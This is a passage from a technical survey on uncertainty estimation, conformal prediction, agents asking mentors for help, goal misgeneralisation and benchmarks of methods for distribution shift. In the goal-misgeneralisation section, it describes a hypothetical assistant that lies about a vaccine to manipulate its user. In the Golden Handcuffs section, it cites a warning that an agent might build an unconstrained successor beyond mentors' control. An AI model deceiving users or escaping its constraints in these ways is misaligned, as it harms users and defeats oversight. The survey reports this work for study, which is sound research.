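Ensembles approximate the search for disagreement among all the models that fit the data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train about five networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point and with the examples in a different order, and average their predictions. The networks should mostly agree on familiar inputs because they all learned from them, but nothing in training makes them agree on unfamiliar ones.

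Averaging several networks' predictions can hide their disagreement. If three networks give "dog" a 95% probability and two give it 5%, the average is 59%, the same as if all five had given it 59%. A common measure of disagreement is H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction), where H(p) = −Σ p log p measures how spread out a prediction is. It is 0.48 in the first case and zero in the second. In the second case, the input may be an ambiguous photograph of a familiar kind. But networks that make the same mistakes also agree, so an unfamiliar input can also get a low score.

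None of these scores is much better than the others on every test. In published results that *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects, an ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, compared with 0.906 for softmax. In a broader comparison by Shafaei and others, the ensemble scored 0.728 and softmax 0.726. Results depended far more on which familiar and novel data were used than on which score was used, and all the scores have done worse on other tests.

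### Split conformal prediction

A novelty score is a poor guide to how often the model will be wrong. In conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, the model returns a set of labels instead of one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at a rate the developer chooses. This rate is called coverage, but the same word is also used for the share of inputs that a selective classifier answers.

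For an error target of 10%, the split version works as follows:

1. Train a model and set aside 99 labelled cases that it hasn't seen.
2. For each of these calibration cases, calculate how badly the model did: 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n cases and an error target α, take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
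4. For a new input, put in the set every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. If a model assigns a patient probabilities of 60% for flu, 30% for a cold and 10% for pneumonia, the set is {flu, cold}. A doctor can then order a test that distinguishes the two.

The proof requires only that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If no scores are tied, the new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true label exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. That probability holds even if the model is badly calibrated or useless, though a useless model produces large sets.

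The 90% is an average over all inputs, so coverage can vary widely between kinds of input. Suppose the sets contain the truth for 95% of day images and 45% of night images. If 90% of the images are day images, coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. With the new camera, which records equal numbers of both, it falls to 70%. The calibration cases and the new ones are no longer exchangeable, and the method does not detect this.

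Single-label sets can also be right less than 90% of the time. If half of the sets contain several labels and always include the true one, the single-label sets that make up the other half can be wrong 20% of the time without breaking the 90% guarantee.

### Repairing the guarantee under shift

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that importance weights can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. Each calibration score has weight w(x) = p*(x)/p0(x), and the new input is added with its own weight and an infinitely bad score. The threshold is the smallest score for which the scores at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight.

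In the camera example, day images have a weight of 0.56 and night images a weight of 5. If the 99 calibration cases are 89 day images and 10 night images, their weights total about 99. A new night image brings the total to 104, so the threshold is the score at which the running total of calibration weights reaches 94.

If only one training image in a thousand showed night, each night image would have a weight of 500. If all 99 calibration cases were day images, their total weight would be about 50. A new night image would then have over 90% of the total weight, so the threshold would be infinite and the prediction set would contain every label, which amounts to abstaining. The method therefore becomes more cautious as it has less relevant evidence, but the developer still has to know or estimate the weights.

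Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that assumes nothing about the shift but needs the true label after each prediction. It adjusts the error target αₜ that the model uses at step t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the error rate the developer wants, γ is a small step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working target by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001.

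Adding up these changes gives a guarantee for any sequence of inputs. The working target can't move far below 0, where the sets contain every label and can't miss, or far above 1, where they are empty and always miss. If it starts at 0.1, the number of misses therefore differs from 10% of the number of predictions by at most 91. After 10,000 predictions, the miss rate is within one percentage point of 10%.

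The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so many of the misses may come right after a shift. A hospital that learns the true diagnosis months later also can't update the threshold in time.

### Robots that ask

KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses split conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the table, the options include picking up either one. KnowNo keeps the options whose probability meets a threshold set using calibration tasks. The robot acts if one option remains and asks a human to choose if there are more.

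If the set contains the right option and the human chooses correctly, the resulting plan is right. With 90% coverage, at least 90% of tasks should get the right plan. Covering each step 90% of the time would be too weak for a task of several steps. If misses were independent, every step of a five-step task would be covered only 59% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences of steps. Its guarantee still requires new tasks and homes to come from the same distribution as those used for calibration.

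### Calibrated support for language-model agents

Uncertainty alone isn't always a good reason to ask for help, because the helper may know no more than the agent. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) base the decision to ask on whether help would improve the result. Their agents are language models that act for a user, and help can come from a person, a database or extra information.

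The missed-support error is the share of cases where the agent acts alone, out of those where help would have materially improved its output. The aim is to ask for help as rarely as possible while keeping this error below a chosen level α. The best policy provably asks when the probability that help would improve the output exceeds a threshold. Chow's rule also uses a threshold, but applies it to the probability that the model is wrong, and its penalty for abstaining doesn't depend on how good the human's answer will be.

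An agent that doesn't ask for help never finds out whether help would have been useful, so the algorithm asks at random in a fraction μ of the cases below the threshold. Suppose μ is 10% and α is 20%. If one of these random requests was useful, it represents about ten similar cases, so the algorithm lowers the threshold by 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7 small steps. A useful request from above the threshold raises it by 0.2 steps. The two movements balance when the agent misses 20% of the cases in which help would have been useful.

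The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, including under distribution shift, but it takes many cases to become informative. With μ at 10% and 95% confidence, the bound allows the error to exceed its target by more than 59 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help would have been useful. After 100,000 such cases, it still allows an excess of about 6 points.

In the experiments, the error approached its target on all four tasks: medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. Kiyani and colleagues also compared their algorithm with letting each of three language models choose when to request support, at the same rate of missed support. Using a score learned from a numerical representation of the prompt led to fewer requests than the models made by themselves in all 12 combinations of task and model. The models' confidence was an unreliable basis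 for requesting support, and using it led to more requests in some combinations.

The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, all much weaker than the best models of 2026, which may be better at judging when to ask for help. The help was also unusually dependable. In the medical task, the model received further symptoms and test results from the dataset, and in mathematics, it received hints from a stronger reasoner. The algorithm also learns from its misses, so an agent has to survive them. A 20% rate of missed support may be tolerable for questions about tables but not for irreversible actions.

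## The view that agents should act cautiously and ask for help

A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a hundred can still be useful. But each of an agent's actions affects the situations it meets next, and some of its errors are catastrophes, meaning it can't recover from them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

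Small risks also accumulate. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the risk per step has to fall from one in a thousand to about one in 100,000.

### Heaven or Hell

Most theory about learning agents concerns regret, which is how much less reward an agent collects than some reference policy would have collected. (A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.) A good algorithm's average regret per step goes to zero over time. It usually achieves this by trying every kind of behaviour and keeping what works.

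In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward for ever (Heaven) and the other to low reward for ever (Hell), and the agent cannot tell from anything it observes beforehand which is which. Swapping the two actions gives a second world that looks the same at the start, so in at least one of the two worlds the agent has at least a 50% chance of ending up in Hell. This is the two-worlds argument, except that the agent gets no second attempt.

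Plaut and colleagues list the assumptions that theorists use to avoid the problem. Some theorists assume that the agent is reset periodically, and others that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious approach compares the agent with the reference policy only in the states that the agent reaches. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

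Without such an assumption, thorough learning is dangerous. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. To learn safely, an agent needs either prior knowledge of what is dangerous or someone to ask.

### Learners that know what they know

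In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a strict standard for cautious learning, "knows what it knows" (KWIK). The learner must never make a wrong prediction, but it may abstain and then see the right answer. It should abstain as few times as possible. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats this as the extreme case of learning with abstention, in which the penalty is infinite for an error and finite for an abstention.

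A learner with a finite list of hypotheses, one of them true, can meet the standard with El-Yaniv and Wiener's policy of abstaining whenever the hypotheses that fit the data disagree. Each time it abstains, the correct answer it then receives rules out at least one hypothesis, so with N hypotheses it abstains at most N − 1 times.

A KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner can have to abstain an enormous number of times. Suppose a machine has n switches and exactly one of the 2^n settings is dangerous. A learner that always predicts "safe" makes only one mistake, but it is catastrophic. A KWIK learner has to abstain on almost every new setting until it finds the dangerous one, which can take 2^n − 1 examples, or over a million for 20 switches. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the requirement of absolute certainty "excessively strong" for this reason.

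### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replaced certainty with a level of pessimism that the designer can set. Their agent is a reinforcement learner, which means that it learns from numerical rewards, here between 0 and 1. It starts with a list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards follow from actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then chooses a policy in three steps:

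1. Take the most probable world-models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a fixed level β.
2. For each policy, find the lowest value (expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) that any of these models gives it.
3. Follow the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. An untried shortcut has a value of 0.9 in the first two and 0.1 in the third, while the usual route has a value of 0.6 in all three. The shortcut's average value is 0.82, so an ordinary agent takes it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers all three models and keeps to the usual route. With β = 0.8, it considers only the first two and takes the shortcut.

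A pessimistic agent explores very little on its own, so it could stay with a poor routine forever. The designer therefore gives it a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, that can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, the agent randomly samples a world-model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount. For example, if the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the value of following the mentor is 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, the chance of deferring is 15%. The agent always defers when its worst-case value is zero.

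Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove a safety result. For any event in a chosen class, the designer can set β so that the agent is very unlikely ever to cause it unless the mentor has caused it first. The designer doesn't have to know which event to worry about.

This can work because the true world-model has a twin, which is identical except that all reward stops once the event occurs. Until the event occurs, the twin predicts the data exactly as well as the true model, so no evidence can lower its probability relative to the true model's. If the true model has a probability of 50% and the twin has one twentieth of that, the twin has 2.5%. With β = 0.98, the agent leaves out models with a total probability below 2%, so it can't leave out the twin, and an action that causes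 the event has a worst-case value of zero.

The mentor only has to act safely. This is an advantage over having a person watch the agent and veto bad actions, because someone whose own actions would never lead to a complicated failure might still not recognise the steps towards one when the agent takes them.

The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both on the agent's lists and that true rewards always stay above some positive minimum. The calculations are intractable when the lists are long enough to plausibly include the true world and policy. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

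### Asking when the last advice is too far away

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses distances between inputs instead of Bayesian inference. In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input x and either acts or asks the mentor, whose policy is π. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of its payoffs. The agent never observes a payoff, since in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was.

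Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to go to zero as the number of rounds T grows, which is much stricter than the usual aim that average regret go to zero. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero.

They assume what they call local generalisation, which limits the harm from applying advice about one input x′ to another input x:

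|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

For example, if L is 0.02 per millimetre, applying a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray to a 3.1 mm spot can change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Local generalisation alone isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent whose share of questions goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. Suppose the inputs from 0 to 1 are divided into 10,000 equal sections, and an independent coin toss decides the safe action in each. The agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked. With a million rounds, 1,000 questions and L = 1, it guesses in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. Local generalisation limits the average risk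 from each wrong action to one in 40,000, but with so many of them, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about one in 77,000.

The positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to come from a class that an ordinary learner could learn. One version requires that the class has a finite VC dimension and that the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. The class of policies that switch a machine off above some temperature has a VC dimension of 1. The VC dimension of the coin-toss policies is unbounded, because their number of sections can grow with T.

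Their algorithm combines a standard learner with a test for novelty:

1. In a small random share of rounds, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently.
2. In the other rounds, pick a candidate at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Find the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action. If it is further away than a set threshold, ask the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise take the proposed action.

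The learner limits how many wrong actions the agent takes, and the novelty test limits the harm each can do. If the agent takes 1,000 wrong actions and each adds at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, the total added risk is at most 1%. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero as T grows.

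### Earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe

An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. They compare the reward the agent earns in the states it reaches with the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. If the agent goes to Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven, it earns one point less than the mentor would have at every later step.

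Their proof has three parts:

- Any learner that normally sees the right action at every step can work from a random sample of questions.
- Adding the novelty test turns this learner into one that avoids catastrophe.
- Any algorithm that is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

The third part holds even though the agent never observes rewards. The agent doesn't observe payoffs either, so it behaves in the same way whatever they are, and its guarantee covers every payoff function that obeys local generalisation, including one chosen afterwards to penalise drifting into states that the mentor would have avoided. If the regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R, the total reward lost over T steps is at most (T + 1)R. With T = 10,000 and R = 0.01, the agent loses at most about 100 points out of a possible 10,000.

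The cost of this approach grows quickly with n, the number of features that describe a state. To place a stored answer within about 0.1 of every point between 0 and 1, ten answers are plenty. Covering ten such features equally finely takes about ten billion. In the theorem, the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring the constants, this gives the following figures:

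| Features | Questions as a share of the first million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 3 | 18% | 10^16 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^404 |

These are worst-case rates, and Plaut and colleagues expect that examples collected in advance would improve them significantly. But for a state with as many features as a camera image, the theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient in principle but gives almost no information about how long that would take.

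The algorithm also has to measure the distance between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of novel inputs, which they describe as a major open problem. Their guarantee is only as good as the mentor's policy, and they have not solved the case where no mentor is available. In the 2024 paper, they suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

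### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen simplified the pessimistic agent of 2020. All real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible. Long experience of good rewards makes it confident about familiar behaviour, but it still believes that anything new might lead to −L, so novelty offers little gain for the risk of a large loss.

The agent maximises expected reward in the ordinary way, but hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If it gives a probability of q to receiving −L for ever, its value is at most

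1 − (L + 1)q.

With L = 1,000 the agent hands over once q reaches about 0.2%, and with L = 10 only once q reaches 18%.

Mentors also take over at random times, to explore safely. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to match or beat its best mentor at almost all steps, and unlike Cohen and Hutter, they give a convergence rate. The random takeovers become rare only slowly. If the agent values each step's reward 1% less than the previous step's, the schedule in the theorem would still leave mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

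The safety theorem covers every event that a short computer program could recognise. If the shortest such program has K bits, and L is at least 2^(K+C) for a fixed constant C, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit doubles the required L, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of at least 10^30 times 2^C. With an L that large, the agent would hand over to a mentor even if the chance of disaster were tiny.

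The agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it can't achieve any result that requires outperforming every mentor. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The ideal agent isn't computable, and they report no experiments.

### Pessimism about fixed data

Developers can use a simpler kind of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn from old records and can't try anything itself. When an agent picks the highest of many uncertain estimates, it tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 treatments, each given to four patients, and each treatment really works half the time. By luck, about 62 of them will have worked for all four patients. An agent that picks the treatment with the best record will almost certainly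 pick one of these and estimate that it always works.

The pessimistic remedy is to subtract a margin of error from each estimate before comparing them. Suppose one treatment worked for 70% of 10,000 patients and another worked for all four patients who received it. With a margin of 1/√n, where n is the number of patients, the first treatment scores 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69 and the second scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent chooses the first.

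If every true value lies within its margin, the agent loses at most twice the margin of the best option, however poor the records are for the others. This is because the chosen option is worth at least its own score, which is at least the best option's score, and that score is at most twice the best option's margin below its true value.

In a task with many steps, the agent's own choices cause distribution shift, because new actions lead to states that the records don't cover. Pessimism keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour. It doesn't help if the world has changed since the records were made, because the margins are then based on outdated information.

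### Treating the stated reward as evidence

An agent can also be wrong about what its designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about the true one. They assume that the designer chose it because it produces good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. In symbols,

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × V),

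where V is the true reward that an agent earns in that environment by following the stated reward, and k reflects how carefully the designer chose. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

A designer tests a delivery robot in a town with paths and grass. The stated reward is −1 for each metre of path and −3 for each metre of grass, with nothing for ice because the town had none. In a colder town, the robot can reach a house by 40 metres of path or 10 metres of ice. If it takes the stated reward literally, it crosses the ice, which carries no penalty. But possible true rewards that differ only in how they treat ice score every route in the first town the same, so the designer's choice of reward gives no information about ice. If −1, −3 and −100 a metre are equally plausible for ice, crossing it gives −347 on average and −1,000 at worst. The path gives −40, so a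 robot that takes this uncertainty into account chooses the path.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues design the robot to avoid states where its estimates of the reward vary widely. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the robot asks the user about such states. This kind of caution requires the robot to represent ice differently from path. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method also needs starting probabilities for the possible true rewards and a feasible way to update them by Bayes' rule, at least approximately.

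### The shifted lava and the moved coin

Ordinary agents lack these safeguards, and two simple games show how they behave. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained agents to cross a small grid by a bridge over lava. Agents lost one point per step and gained 50 for reaching the goal. In the test, the bridge was one cell higher or lower than in training.

After a million training steps, two leading algorithms of the time, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the test. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. Leike and colleagues say an agent could succeed by looking where the lava is and steering around it, or by planning a route that stays far from the lava in case it moves. They trained the agents on only one map, which did little to encourage either behaviour. Training on many maps would probably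 have helped, but then the test would no longer have measured strong generalisation.

The lava agents mostly failed to do anything sensible, but an agent can also stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. This happened in CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and gets its only reward from a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

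In goal misgeneralisation, an agent's abilities carry over to a new distribution but its goal doesn't. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a hypothetical assistant that has learned to book meetings in restaurants. When the user has good reason to avoid restaurants, the assistant lies about how well a vaccine works to get the user to go. Because it keeps its abilities, this assistant would do more harm than one that had broken down.

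A CoinRun agent can collect many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so a success rate near 60% is little evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

Broader training helps here. Langosco and colleagues found that the more often they placed the coin at random in training, the less often the agent ran past it. But a developer has to know that the coin's position matters, and the training reward doesn't reveal the problem. When the coin is always on the right, an agent that has learned to go right gets the same reward as one that has learned to get the coin.

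An agent may not correct itself after bad results in deployment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured locations in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the locations in a very bad order, the agent followed that partner too, even though its inputs included the penalties it received.

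### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Khanh and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a mentor for help. The mentor, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins, supplied the next action when asked. They tested each method on 1,000 levels.

They first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure what to do, for instance when its most probable action had an unusually low probability. All five measures of uncertainty they tried improved on never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the wall at the far right and finding no coin there. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, although only the coin's position had changed.

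The thresholds came from training levels. A threshold that would have made the agent ask a question on 20% of training steps also made it ask on close to 20% of test steps. By these measures, the test levels as a whole looked hardly more unfamiliar to the agent than the training levels.

Trinh and colleagues then tried a novelty detector, applied either to the image on the screen or to the agent's internal features. Both versions did better than the uncertainty measures, though the image version only barely. But asking for help at random moments also clearly beat the uncertainty measures, and it did about as well as the novelty detector. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

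To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than every other method. The policy given the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy given only the agent's internal features asked more often when the coin wasn't visible (13.4%) than when it was (6.1%), and mostly near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. Going right had been enough to succeed in training, so the agent had never needed to detect the coin.

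This experiment used only one game, and the mentor answered instantly, with no penalty for asking. Still, it shows a weakness in the theorems, which rely on an accurate measure of distance between states. If an agent's features leave out the coin, the measured distance between a familiar level and one with a moved coin is almost zero, so the agent has no reason to ask for help.

### What developers tell their models

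Anthropic gives similar advice in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It asks Claude to use special caution before destructive actions during autonomous work, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before such an action. Since waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, Anthropic also asks Claude to look for ways to keep working in the meantime, such as making choices that people can easily reverse.

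The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could cause against the disruption of asking the user a question. They also tell models to work within an agreed scope, which can include points where they must stop for approval.

Both companies base caution mainly on an action's possible consequences, and much less on how unfamiliar the situation is. A model can follow such a rule without a novelty detector, as long as it recognises destructive actions such as deleting a database. The rule gives less protection when a harmful action looks routine. Unlike the theorems, it also comes with no guarantee that the model will follow it.

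## Do methods built for shift beat plain training?

Importance weighting, IRM and group DRO each assume that something particular stays the same between training and use. If they predict no better than plain training on real shifts, the shifts may leave nothing useful unchanged, the methods may fail to find what is unchanged, or plain training may find it anyway.

Better evidence on whether methods built for shift beat plain training comes from researchers who tuned every method in the same way. A paper that introduces a method isn't enough on its own, because the researchers may have tuned their method more carefully than the baseline, as happened with IRM on Coloured MNIST.

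### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed from seven image datasets, each divided into environments (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). One dataset has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Another has handwritten digits rotated by different angles, and a third is Coloured MNIST. They held out each environment in turn and trained on the rest.

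Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared plain training with eight other methods, including IRM, group DRO and CORAL, which penalises differences between environments in the mean and covariance of a network's features. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and hidden environment. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

| Accuracy in the hidden environment (%) | Average of seven datasets | Coloured MNIST | Coloured MNIST, settings chosen on the hidden environment |
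|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |

CORAL had the highest average, 0.2 points above plain training. No matter how Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings, no method's average beat plain training's by more than one point. Their version of plain training also beat the best earlier results on all four datasets where they made that comparison. They credit a larger network, careful tuning and heavy data augmentation, and accept that other methods might gain from the same techniques. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021), which later used the testbed, found that the published code and random seeds did not reproduce the published numbers exactly, because they generated different settings.

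The 52% on Coloured MNIST is an average that includes a complete failure in one environment. In the environments described earlier, colour agrees with the label 80%, 90% and 10% of the time. If the 80% or the 90% environment is held out of training, colour predicts opposite labels in the two that remain, so plain training should rely on shape and score about 75%. If the 10% environment is held out, plain training should rely on colour and score about 10%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53%.

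IRM avoids much of this failure, but only when its settings are chosen using data from the hidden environment. Even then, it averaged 1.8 points lower than plain training on the other six datasets.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Coloured MNIST differs in kind from those six datasets. The six probably involve only covariate shift, under which Arjovsky and colleagues had expected plain training to have a good chance of working. DomainBed is therefore strong evidence against a general advantage for these methods, but it provides little evidence about shifts in p(y|x). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubt that some of the tasks are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few.

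### Tumour detection at a new hospital

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with people in the relevant fields to assemble ten datasets for testing methods on shifts that arise in practice. One is Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset that Miller and colleagues also used. It has 50 slides of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into about 450,000 small patches.

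They trained on data from three hospitals, used a fourth to choose settings, and tested on the fifth, which they picked because its patches looked the most distinctive. They trained ten networks from scratch with each method.

| Accuracy (%) | Training hospitals | Hospital used for choosing settings | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |
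| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |

Runs of the same method differed so much at the test hospital that the gap between plain training and group DRO could easily be due to chance. The gap with IRM is a little under two standard errors, and the gap with CORAL is more than three. For both IRM and CORAL, tuning picked the smallest penalty available, the one closest to plain training.

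When Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that the hospital's patches were not simply harder to classify. Adding one labelled slide was far more effective than using any of the three special methods.

Knowing what differs between hospitals also helps. Laboratories stain tissue in slightly different colours, and Koh and colleagues cite work by Tellez and others that found this to be the main difference between hospitals in similar data. On a variant of the dataset, training on copies of the images with altered stain colours could close the gap between old and new hospitals. This method is also built for shift, but the developer specifies what will change, whereas IRM has to learn it from three hospitals' data.

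Koh and colleagues therefore set up two leaderboards for Camelyon17. On one, developers must train from scratch and may not use colour augmentation. The other allows colour augmentation and networks pretrained on other data, so a high score there may not come from a better general-purpose training method. The best of Miller and colleagues' networks reached 95% accuracy at the test hospital.

Plain training had the best score on eight of the ten WILDS datasets. CORAL did slightly better on photographs from wildlife cameras (32.8 against 31.0). The only large gain was on CivilComments, where models identify toxic online comments and are scored on their accuracy for the demographic group they do worst on. Group DRO raised that accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. Koh and colleagues left out datasets on which shift did little damage, so these results don't show how often shift is harmful.

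### Simple balancing against group DRO

CivilComments differs from the hospital task because every group in the test also occurs in training. Only the groups' proportions matter, and the training examples are labelled by group. Group DRO was designed for this situation and clearly beats plain training. But when Sagawa and colleagues compared it with sampling the groups equally, their results suggested that much of the benefit comes from knowing the groups.

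Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested a cruder remedy. They cut every group down to the size of the smallest one by discarding examples, then trained as usual. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Plain training | Equal-sized groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
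| CelebA | 79.7 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so this method kept only 224 of the 4,795 training images. It still did at least as well as group DRO and trained about seven times as fast. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data in this way can help a linear classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

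MultiNLI is an exception. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because its spurious feature, the presence of negation words, helps the classifier in only a small proportion of cases. The loss of data is probably not the cause, because a version that kept all the examples and sampled the groups at equal rates reached only 69.6%.

In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, tuning mattered more than the choice of training method. They chose the settings and stopping point by accuracy on the worst group in a labelled validation set. Choosing by average accuracy lowered plain training's score by 15.6 points, while Group DRO's lead over plain training was 7 points. Tuning probably also explains much of the difference between their 85.5% for plain training on Waterbirds and the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reported.

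### How often the relation of label to input changes

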